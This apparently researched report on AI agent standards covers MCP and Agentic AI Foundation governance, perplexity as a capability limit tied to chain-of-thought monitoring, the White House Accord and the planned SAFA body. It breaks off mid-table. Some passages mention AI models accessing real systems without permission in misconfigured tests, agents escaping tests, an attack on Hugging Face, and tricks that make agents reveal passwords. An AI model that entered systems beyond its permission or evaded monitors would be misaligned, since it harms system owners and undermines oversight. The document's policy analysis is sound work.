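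OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. Exame notes that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants the industry to adopt.

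His proposal does badly on the four questions. It would bind developers that agree to it, but Pachocki named no initial limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers could cross the limit once they reach a milestone in their ability to monitor AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

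The metric has problems too, several of which Pachocki lists himself. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have prevented very little of the progress in that period.

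Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. If one model treats "invoice" as a single token and another splits it into two, the same total uncertainty is divided by more tokens for the second, which gets a lower score. Microsoft avoided this problem with its published score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base by using OpenAI's test data and the same method of splitting text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access a special case and suggested bits per byte as a future measure, which divides by the length of the text however the model splits it.

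Even with a perfect score for the model, a finance director wouldn't know when to let an agent pay invoices unattended, because that also depends on the agent's tools and permissions. The adviser in Observer says companies haven't agreed on what counts as appropriate oversight of agents. He points to banks, which have pooled anonymised records of operational losses under common definitions since 2002. Their database now holds more than a million events. With similar records, deployers could choose a limit, such as one wrong payment in 10,000, and defend it. Until then, a contract should state its own limit and specify the test data.

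#### The matter is commercially sensitive

Hindustan Times reports that developers usually treat scores like these as trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic had not followed OpenAI's example when thezvi wrote. He suggested that securities law might be why, since Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

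When figures are genuinely secret, negotiators can often have an independent body receive them in confidence and publish only whether each company met the limit. But companies may also call a matter sensitive because they benefit from leaving it out of the specification. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant developer could gain from an identity system that doesn't recognise its competitors' agents. It helps to ask which party would lose business if the missing clause were added.

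#### The matter belongs to courts and legislators

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A standard for verifying nationality might have prevented the blanket shutdown. But the engineers writing it couldn't have decided whether the government may exclude foreigners, what personal data a company may collect or how a user can appeal.

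Liability is similar. Companies can divide losses among themselves by contract, but they can't take away the rights of the supplier that closed, because it never signed. Chan and colleagues note that a federal statute gives US consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Negotiators are usually right to leave such questions to legislators, but the text should say that they have done so. Otherwise a reader may assume the question doesn't matter.

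### Is a narrow standard better?

The best argument for leaving things out of a specification is speed. If MCP's developers had tried to settle liability and oversight first, they might still be negotiating. Chan and colleagues point out that a communication protocol is useful only if both sides adopt it, so delay is especially harmful to this kind of standard. This doesn't apply to oversight layers and rollbacks, which they say are useful even if few companies adopt them. A company can therefore adopt a narrow protocol for connections and add its own safeguards immediately.

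A narrow standard may not stay easy to revise. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another how to route internet traffic, lets any network claim a route without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have still been slow to adopt a version with verifiable routes, because leaving a common protocol puts a network at a disadvantage until enough others leave too. MCP's maintainers could still make a major break with earlier versions in July 2026, but that may become harder as more companies depend on the protocol.

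The main objection is that buyers will mistake conformance for safety. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates can create "a false sense of security" and cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Edelman called this adverse selection, since an easily obtained seal is most useful to a site that customers would otherwise distrust. An MCP test is less misleading because it does check the messages it is supposed to check. But a careless vendor can pass it as easily as a careful one, and has more reason to advertise the result.

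On balance the narrow standard is better, provided that its authors also control what companies can claim about it. They could add a short list of harms that the standard doesn't address, and a rule such as this:

> A claim of conformance MUST name the version tested and MUST NOT imply that the test covered the agent's decisions.

This would take the negotiators very little time, since they wouldn't have to agree on how to prevent any of those harms. Vendors may still object, because the shorter claim is better for sales.

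## Choosing a forum and agreeing a technical standard with rivals

A drafter who has found the gaps in a specification must then persuade competitors to close them. How hard that is depends mostly on what happens to a company that refuses. A company will usually agree if refusing would cut it off from everyone else's products. But if it can save money by refusing while its rivals pay for a safeguard, it may never agree, and its rivals may then withdraw too.

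### Agreeing on a shared protocol

Suppose two vendors of invoice assistants, Alder and Birch, have each designed a protocol for sending queries to suppliers. Both earn more if they use the same protocol, because suppliers then need only one connector. Each would prefer its own, because its engineers already know it. The table gives invented profits in millions of euros, with Alder's first.

| | Birch uses Alder's protocol | Birch uses its own |
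|---|---|---|
| **Alder uses its own** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Alder uses Birch's protocol** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

If both use Alder's protocol, Birch earns 2 and would earn only 1 by leaving, so it stays. The same holds for Alder if both use Birch's. Either shared choice is therefore stable without enforcement. The firms can still argue for months about which protocol to use, because each earns a million euros more if its own is chosen.

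The two firms do badly if they choose without talking. Let p be the chance that Alder insists on its own protocol. Birch then earns an average of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by accepting Alder's protocol, and p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, by insisting on its own. These are equal when p is 2/3, and the same calculation applies to Alder. If both firms insist two times in three, neither can gain by changing its own behaviour, but they end up with different protocols five times in nine. Each earns about 1.67 on average, less than the 2 it would earn if both used its rival's protocol.

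Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988) analyses this kind of game. It compares a committee, where firms negotiate before committing themselves, with a market, where either firm can commit alone and hope the other follows. In their model, the committee takes longer but reaches agreement more often, and it performs better overall even after accounting for the delay. It performs better still if members can also commit alone during the talks, probably because this gives the other side a reason to stop arguing.

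The market route seems to have gone wrong with the shopping protocols of September 2025. Google's AP2 and OpenAI's ACP came out in the same month, so neither company had time to follow the other. A shop that wants customers from both companies' assistants may now have to support two systems.

Alder can also make its protocol more attractive to Birch. The firms earn 5 million in total on either protocol, so if Alder paid Birch half a million, each would have 2.5 million. Companies seldom pay rivals to adopt a standard, but they do hand control of it to a neutral owner. Birch is reluctant partly because it fears that Alder will later change the protocol to suit its own products, and a neutral owner makes that less likely.

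### Agreeing on a safeguard that costs money

Now suppose Alder and Birch are each deciding whether to test every release of their assistants against simulated suppliers, to catch mass payment delays like the one that closed the packaging supplier. Testing costs a firm 2. Each firm that tests also increases customers' trust in invoice assistants in general, which is worth 1.5 to Alder and 1.5 to Birch.

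| | Birch tests | Birch doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Alder doesn't test** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both firms test, each receives 1.5 from its own tests and 1.5 from the other's, and pays 2, for a profit of 1. If Birch then stops, it still receives 1.5 from Alder's tests and pays nothing, so its profit rises to 1.5. If Alder has already stopped, Birch loses 0.5 by testing alone and breaks even by stopping. Each firm does better by stopping whatever the other does, so both end up with nothing, although both would prefer the profit of 1 from testing together.

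Adding members doesn't solve this. If ten firms test, each earns 13, but any one of them could stop testing and earn 13.5. A long list of signatories therefore shows that many companies like the agreement, but it is poor evidence that they will keep it unless leaving carries a penalty of more than 0.5.

A drafter can sometimes make a costly safeguard a requirement for compatibility. If banks reject every large payment that arrives without a signed approval, a vendor that drops its approval screen can no longer send them large payments. This works only when the messages show whether the safeguard was used. A bank can't tell from a payment instruction whether Alder tested its latest release, so a protocol committee is well suited to agreeing on signed approvals but not on testing.

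### How MCP spread among Anthropic's rivals

MCP's history fits the compatibility game well. It began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's teams had, according to the company's product chief in the announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic published it in November 2024. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would support MCP, and Google said the same in April. By December 2025, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it.

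Anthropic still controlled MCP throughout that period, so neutral ownership can't explain why its rivals adopted it. They more likely did so because MCP was free to use and already had servers. A company that launched its own format would have had to persuade the developers of those servers to rewrite them. AI companies also compete mainly on their models, and MCP connects those models to other companies' tools.

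Anthropic donated MCP to the AAIF on 9 December 2025, saying it wanted the protocol to stay "open, neutral, and community-driven". It probably had a commercial reason too. Rivals that depend on a competitor's protocol have a motive to create their own version, and with competing versions MCP would have lost the wide compatibility that made it useful.

The clearest benefit claimed for the move is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply an interactive form or chart. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and Nalley (2026), in *AAIF’s First Quarter Success Story*, writes that the AAIF's neutral governance made this collaboration possible. He chairs the foundation's board, so he has an interest in the claim. The extension came out on 26 January, seven weeks after the donation, so some of the work had probably begun before the donation. Still, ChatGPT and Claude both support the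 extension, so developers don't have to write each form twice.

Other companies could also publish a protocol, let others use it without permission, and then hand it over once rivals depend on it. The drawback is that rivals have no vote on the early design. OpenAI and Google accepted that for MCP, but they might not for a protocol that governs payments or identity, where early choices are harder to undo.

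### Comparing four forums

A forum sets the rules for the argument. The table compares four that a company might use for an agent standard.

| | Linux Foundation project | IETF | ISO | Closed consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A technical committee, chosen as the project's charter provides | Individuals; a chair judges whether there is rough consensus | National standards bodies, with one vote each | The founding companies |
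| Who pays | Mostly corporate members | Meeting fees, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society | National bodies, and buyers of the standards | The founders, and sometimes other members |
| Speed | Often months | Often years | Usually about three years | Potentially the fastest |
| Patents | Depends on the charter and licence | Participants must disclose patents they know of | Holders declare whether they will license on reasonable terms | Whatever the members agree |
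| Openness | Public text and code; some meetings open | Anyone can join the mailing lists; all text is free | Access through a national body; most final texts are for sale | By invitation |

The official voters don't always have the most influence. Anyone can argue on an IETF mailing list, but a company that pays five engineers to follow the discussion for two years will usually have more influence than one that sends a single comment. The IETF decides by rough consensus, which means the group has addressed objections even if some people still disagree, so persistence matters. At ISO, a draft normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A company therefore has to persuade its own national body first, and then other countries.

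A closed consortium avoids most of this. EMVCo, which maintains the specifications for chip cards, belongs to six card networks, and they make the final decisions. Such a group can move quickly because it has few members to satisfy, but the shops and banks that must implement its specifications may resent them. Private meetings between competitors also raise antitrust questions, which SAFA's founders will have to address.

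#### Patents

A company should read a forum's patent rules before the technical text, because a member with a patent on a method the standard requires may be able to charge everyone who conforms. IETF participants have to disclose such patents but don't have to license them for free. ISO's "reasonable" licensing terms may also include a fee.

Intellectual property terms vary across the Linux Foundation's projects. The Joint Development Foundation is an affiliate that sets up standards projects. Its *Membership Agreement* (2023) leaves the terms to each working group's charter, so two groups in one project can have different rules. The software libraries of the Agent Name Service have used the MIT licence, which doesn't mention patents, but the website It's FOSS reports that new code must use the Apache 2.0 licence. Under Apache 2.0, contributors license any patents that their own contributions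 would infringe. A company that contributes nothing could still demand payment for its patents.

#### Research on the choice of forum

In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole consider an owner that wants a standards body to endorse its technology. A body that favours owners asks them for few concessions, but its endorsement persuades fewer users. The owner therefore looks for the friendliest body that users will still believe. A friendly body is enough if the technology is strong, but the owner of a weaker technology needs a stricter body or has to concede more, for example by licensing its patents for free. Lerner, Tirole and Benjamin Chiao later examined the rules of dozens of standards bodies and found that those friendlier to owners did demand fewer concessions.

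A company deciding whether to adopt a standard can apply the model by asking what the standard's owner gave up. Anthropic gave up formal ownership of a protocol that its rivals already used, which is more than it needed to give up according to the model. If an owner keeps control of a protocol that has few users, companies that adopt it have to trust the owner a lot.

Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business, the IETF took longer and longer to agree on standards. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) links the slowdown to fights over who would profit. Simcoe measured commercial involvement partly from participants' email addresses and used the IETF's non-binding documents, which companies have less reason to fight over, as a comparison. He found the delay in the standards that companies had a stake in.

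Commercial interests have shaped agent standards from the start, so drafters should expect similar delays at the IETF. Settling the choices that could cost members money before they have products that depend on them probably helps. A finance director who needs a spending limit for an invoice assistant next spring can't wait for a committee to agree on a common format, and should put the limit in a contract with the bank instead.

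The MCP project is the obvious place to agree a change to MCP itself. The IETF is better suited to a shared method of identifying agents, which banks, shops and software companies would all have to trust, and many of the people who maintain OAuth already work there. ISO makes more sense for a control standard that a company wants customers in many countries to recognise, if the company can wait.

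### How the Agentic AI Foundation works

On the AAIF's *News* page, Anthropic describes the AAIF as "a directed fund under the Linux Foundation". A directed fund is a pool of money for a particular purpose, with a board that decides how to spend it. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which covers another such fund, states that the fund's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for technical projects. It also refers to future changes that the fund's own board may make to the charter. A company that joins the AAIF has reason to find out who can amend the AAIF's charter, because membership benefits are subject to the charter and can change at any time.

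Members' rights depend on what they pay. The fees below come from AAIF's membership page in October 2026 and are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Fee | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; limit of eight members, all places taken | A seat on the Governing Board; nominations for officers and all standing committees; direct input on which projects to accept |
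| Gold | $200,000 | Nominations for a shared Gold seat on the board, filled by election; can chair working groups |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can join, propose and chair working groups; can nominate people to some committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Can take part and propose working groups; no vote and no seat on the board |

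A furniture maker with 300 employees would pay $20,000 as a newcomer, but $95,000 if it belonged to a group with 6,000 employees, because the foundation counts everyone in the parent company.

The Governing Board sets the foundation's strategy and appointed a Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. The committee has one representative from each of the eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It meets every two weeks, and anyone can attend as an observer or watch the recordings.

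In February 2026 the board also set up seven working groups, which propose solutions to the board and the Technical Committee. The identity and trust group works on how agents establish trust for a transaction while a person stays involved. Others cover agentic commerce, security and privacy, and keeping records of what agents do.

The foundation's membership grew from 146 on 24 February (AAIF, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 97 New Members*, 2026) to 190 by 18 May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026) and 305 on 22 October (AAIF, *Agentic AI Foundation Surpasses 300 Members in Less Than One Year*, 2026). The new members that autumn included Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada. NIST, the US government's standards agency, joined as an Associate and therefore takes part without a vote.

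The total is a good measure of interest in agent standards but not of how many organisations share in the decisions. At least 29 companies joined as Gold members between February and October, and they share a single seat. At list prices they would together pay $5.8 million, about twice the $2.8 million from the eight Platinum members.

### Do the funders set the technical direction?

Defenders of this arrangement usually say that the funders pay for staff, events and infrastructure, while each project's engineers decide what its specification contains. Linux Foundation charters commonly separate these roles. The charter of KernelCI (2026), a project that tests the core of the Linux operating system, makes a technical steering committee responsible for all technical oversight. If MCP's maintainers reject a change, a Platinum member can't simply buy its inclusion, and there seems to be no public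 case of the AAIF's board overruling the maintainers.

But technical direction also includes which projects the foundation accepts and which problems they tackle first, and the funders clearly have a large say in those decisions. The Technical Committee that reviews new projects consists entirely of representatives of Platinum members. In spring 2026, AAIF's *Members* page listed "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects" among the benefits of Platinum membership. The October wording, "direct input", is weaker, but the committee had the same make-up when Nalley described it.

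AAIF's guide to submitting a project also advises newcomers to join a working group because "that's where priorities actually get set". Nalley wrote in February that Platinum members chaired the groups, although he also mentioned Gold chairs in the same paragraph. Silver members can now chair groups too, but this helps a small company only if it can spare somebody to do the work. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's own blog, Pineda (2026) reports that members arrived with useful experience but found it unclear how to contribute.

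The people who write the text often work for the funders. Paul Carleton, for instance, is a core maintainer of MCP and a member of Anthropic's technical staff. This is normal in open source software, since somebody has to pay the engineers, and he doesn't necessarily follow orders from Anthropic's management when he reviews a proposal. But an employer can influence a protocol through the staff time it pays for, without using any board seat it holds.

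So the claim is roughly right about individual clauses but wrong about the agenda. An outsider could test it further by counting how many of MCP's accepted proposals came from people whose employers don't hold a Platinum seat. If few did, the separation in the charters would matter less than it appears to.

Some critics object to the fees themselves. On a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, one member said the AAIF looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees of the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, another open source body, and said the fees mostly paid for administrative salaries. He is right that fees are common. The stronger complaint is that the number of Platinum seats is fixed at eight, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed place on the board until one of the eight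 leaves.

### The Agent Name Service's first committee

In May 2026 Infoblox and GoDaddy announced their support for two related standards for naming and finding agents. Infoblox was promoting DNS-AID, and GoDaddy was helping to develop the Agent Name Service (ANS). The companies said that no single vendor or small group of vendors should control how AI agents are named, discovered or verified.

Six months later ANS became a Linux Foundation project with a technical steering committee of five. It's FOSS reports that GoDaddy staff hold three of the seats. Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online hold the other two. The charter requires an election within 12 months. Its rule that no company may hold half or more of the seats applies only after that election, and would then limit GoDaddy to two seats on a committee of five. Until then GoDaddy staff have a majority,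 which could last until November 2027.

An innocent explanation for this is that GoDaddy had been running ANS for months before the Linux Foundation became involved, as It's FOSS noted in an earlier article, and a committee of people who had never worked on the code would have made slow progress. The charter also provides for public meetings and decisions, so outsiders can see how the three GoDaddy members vote.

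But early decisions tend to last. By the time of the election, companies may have built products on whatever the first committee decided. The specification already runs to seven documents, on topics including naming, registration and the public log, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026). GoDaddy sells domain names, and every agent in ANS needs a domain. Its advantage is limited because operators can use a domain they already own, but it would still benefit from rules that encouraged a separate domain for each agent.

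The IETF doesn't provide much of a check either. Courtney and colleagues filed their April 2026 draft as an independent submission, a route that doesn't need working-group consensus and can't produce an IETF standard.

A2A uses a different arrangement. Its committee has eight seats, each of which belongs to a named company, according to the Agent2Agent project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*. They include Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce. No company can outvote the rest, but a company without a seat can't win one by doing good work on the protocol, unless the rules change. ANS will probably have the fairer system once it has held its election. A company that wants to rely on ANS before then could ask the committee to put a simple rule in writing:

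> Any decision made before the first election MUST be open to review by the elected committee, if two of its members request it.

A majority that expects to be fair has little reason to refuse this.

### Who stayed out of Agentic Resource Discovery

Google introduced Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), the system for finding agents and tools, with launch partners such as Cisco, GitHub, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia and Snowflake, according to heise online's *Agentic Resource Discovery*. Forkast noticed that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't on the list, although both are Platinum members of the AAIF. Neither appears to have given a public reason.

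The absence of Anthropic and OpenAI from the list of launch partners is weak evidence of a dispute, because the list shows only who had agreed to appear in an announcement by a certain date. Forkast takes it as a sign of growing tension in the industry. That is possible, because whoever runs the most popular registry will influence which tools agents find, and Anthropic and OpenAI may not want Google to have that position. However, ARD can list MCP servers, so Anthropic's protocol may benefit even if Anthropic does not take part, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets either company adopt ARD later without Google's permission.

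They also lose little by waiting for now. A search system is worth joining once many companies have published catalogues, and a large developer can let others find the early faults. A rival catalogue format from OpenAI or Anthropic would be much better evidence of a split than waiting is, since tool vendors might then have to maintain two files. In the meantime, a supplier risks little by publishing its own catalogue file, since it would waste perhaps a day's work if ARD failed.

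## Agreeing safety commitments with rivals and governments

A company loses little by waiting to adopt a shared catalogue format. But if it holds back on a costly safeguard, it saves money and still benefits from its rivals' spending, as Birch did when it left the testing to Alder. A government can change this by penalising companies that hold back. In September 2026 the US government instead had the heads of six companies sign a joint promise, the Accord.

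The politicians who announced the voluntary accord were open about its limits. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that it "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). President Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other".

### The Accord's four layers

Mascellino reports that the Accord is two pages long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's main clauses, which commit each company to four layers of controls and audits.

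| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Which tests to run; what result would delay a release |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that problems get fixed | The team's budget; whether it can overrule a product manager |
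| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the same controls work | Who does it, how often and with what access |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | Who counts as independent; how long a fix may take |

Outsiders will probably rely most on the external auditor, but the auditor only assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's only control on its agents is an employee who reads 50 of their logs every Friday. If the employee does this, an honest auditor has to report that the control is operating as intended, even if the agents produce a million logs a week. A drafter can close this gap by also asking the auditor to assess whether the controls are adequate for the risks.

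The auditor's report goes to the board committee. None of the four clauses requires the company to publish the report or show it to the other signatories, so it is hard to see how the signatories could police each other. The committee's independence may also be limited. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

The four layers deal mainly with containment, one of the seven functions that an agreement about agents can cover. They don't cover who can stop an agent or how quickly. They also don't require a company that finds its agent in somebody else's system to tell the owner, which is a surprising omission two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

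The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* concludes that the Accord's commitments don't appear to go much further than leading developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had recently offered outside evaluators "employee-like access", which is more specific than anything in the Accord. The Accord may still go beyond what some other signatories had promised.

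### Access in "unintended ways"

The clause most relevant to agents is at the end of the first layer. The controls are supposed to ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino links it to the incidents of the summer. The published wording doesn't define its main terms, and several of them could cause a dispute:

- **"Unintended"** leaves open whose intention counts. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the testers and the owners of the three real systems would have answered differently.
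- **"Access"** might or might not include a failed attempt, such as an agent that tries a thousand passwords without success.
- **"Technical systems"** may not cover every harmful contact. An agent that sends the police a false tip through a public web form has used the form in the ordinary way.
- **"Hack"** may stand alone or may go with "in unintended ways". On the second reading, intended hacking is allowed, and developers need that for cybersecurity tests.
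- **"Ensure"** sounds like a guarantee, but here it describes the purpose of the controls. A company whose agent broke into a bank could reply that its controls were robust and had failed anyway.
- **"Frontier models"**, the models whose developers need the controls, has no threshold. On the day of the signing Trump also ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, Business Standard reports, but that is a different term.

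According to CNA, the White House's December statement refers to models that access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Adding "digital" probably helps, but replacing "unintended" with "unexpected" makes the wording worse. A developer whose agent escapes from one test in twelve expects it to happen again, so the next escape would be unintended but not unexpected. An agent that finds a quicker, fully authorised route to a file has done something unexpected but harmless. The change may well be accidental, but a signatory should still ask which word applies.

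A better clause would refer to the permission of the system's owner, which is easier to establish than anyone's intention:

> A signatory's agent MUST NOT enter or try to enter another party's system without the owner's permission. The signatory MUST notify the owner within 72 hours of discovering a breach.

Permission could be general, as when a shop opens its website to the public. Under this wording, Anthropic's misconfigured tests would have been breaches whatever the models had been told, and a tester could confirm this by asking the three owners whether they had given permission. Permission is often unclear on the open web, but companies could list the difficult cases in an annex.

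### The milestones of 3 December

Two months after the signing, the administration and the companies set dates for "four central goals" of the Accord (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). CNA gives the dates and verbs as follows.

| Date | Step | Verb | What an outsider could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "Agreed" | The name of its head |
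| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" | The auditor's name and terms of engagement |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" | The published document |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" | The text of the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Have a board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim" | The date and the members present |

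CNA used the word "agreed", and the White House used the other two verbs. The dates aren't legally binding, so the choice of verb affects only how embarrassing it would be to miss one.

A company can meet the December step on controls by announcing how it will introduce them, without having any in operation. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the statement at greater length and describes what is due as a "roadmap and timeline".

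The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but do not need minimum standards until a month later, so the auditor may start work before there are standards to audit against. The board committee could then review compliance with standards that are a few days old. A company that had no auditor on 3 December had four weeks to find one, which would favour a firm it already knew.

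It isn't clear whether the six companies will share the same minimum standards, because "minimum internal standards" could mean that each company writes its own. The Accord provides for regular meetings to establish standards and best practices, and a common minimum would be a sensible first item.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stricter standards body with fewer members. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for companies to agree common safety standards. The three companies were already in talks by then, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI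 confirmed the work on 15 September, and the body's name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), became public on 24 September.

The fullest account of SAFA's planned work is by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article that summarises The Information's reporting for Chinese readers. SAFA would have four tasks:

1. Support tests of models by third parties before release.
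2. Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments.
4. Accredit independent auditors.

The last task would fill a gap in the Accord, under which each company chooses its auditor by its own criteria. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that the center had enough resources.

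The group had discussed Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a possible scientific adviser, although it hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, so she would bring relevant experience. But if METR sought accreditation from SAFA, she would have to stay out of that decision.

#### Why the founders went ahead without the government

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not get enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

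Five days after that account appeared, Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". The most likely reason they signed is that the Accord required much less of them than a federal body would have. Drafters often have to choose between a strict agreement and one that many parties will sign. One solution is a short agreement that everyone signs and a stricter one for those who are willing. The Accord and SAFA may end up working this way, although nobody seems to have planned it.

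#### Has SAFA launched?

The Information reported that SAFA's founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch appears to have been reported by early December, although at least one news aggregator has described SAFA as already operating. Until the founders publish a charter, a contract shouldn't refer to SAFA's standards or to a "SAFA-accredited" auditor.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

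The three founders already belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they set up with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The agreement presumably covers tricks that make an agent reveal its passwords, so one member can warn the others before criminals try them on their products.

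SAFA's planners want a body with more power to act than the forum, one that can inspect as well as share information. According to 李, one person who had worked with the forum was sceptical and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation. That is a fair warning, so SAFA should be able to name a task that the forum can't do. Accrediting auditors is probably the best candidate.

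### Where FINRA gets its power

SAFA's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body that regulates American brokers. It is attractive because it combines industry expertise with real penalties. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers false information. But FINRA's power comes largely from federal law.

| Source of power | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
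|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary; rules for membership undecided |
| Penalties | Can fine or expel a firm and bar a person from the industry | Not set out |
| Information | Can demand documents and testimony from its members | Incident reports; possibly tests of models |
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most rules, hears appeals against penalties and inspects FINRA | None |

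Compulsory membership matters most, because a broker that resigns from FINRA over a fine can't go on serving the public. SAFA could impose only penalties that its members would rather accept than leave, since a developer could quit over a ruling and still sell its models.

SEC oversight also protects both brokers and the public. A broker can appeal a penalty to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also reject the industry's rules, which gives the public some assurance that they aren't lenient. SAFA would have to build substitutes, such as an appeals panel and a board made up mostly of outsiders. Critics doubt this would be enough. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wouldn't be sufficient for AI, Stan reports.

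FINRA's history is more encouraging for SAFA than it looks from the table. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC in 1939, but Congress didn't make membership compulsory until 1983. Before then, the association relied heavily on a commercial incentive. Members gave one another discounts on securities and could deny those discounts to outsiders, so most firms that wanted to compete had to join.

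SAFA could look for a similar incentive, such as lower insurance premiums for accredited companies. But Congress had specifically allowed the brokers' association to treat outsiders worse. If three AI companies did the same without that permission, they could face an antitrust suit.

### What rivals may share

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, but it doesn't stop rivals from writing standards together. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. They are much stricter about agreements on prices, output or how to divide customers.

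A good motive isn't a defence by itself. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled, in effect, that companies may not suppress competition on the grounds that it is bad for the public.

This greatly affects what AI companies can discuss. The table is a rough guide to US law, and other countries' competition laws may also apply.

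| Subject | Risk | Safer approach |
|---|---|---|
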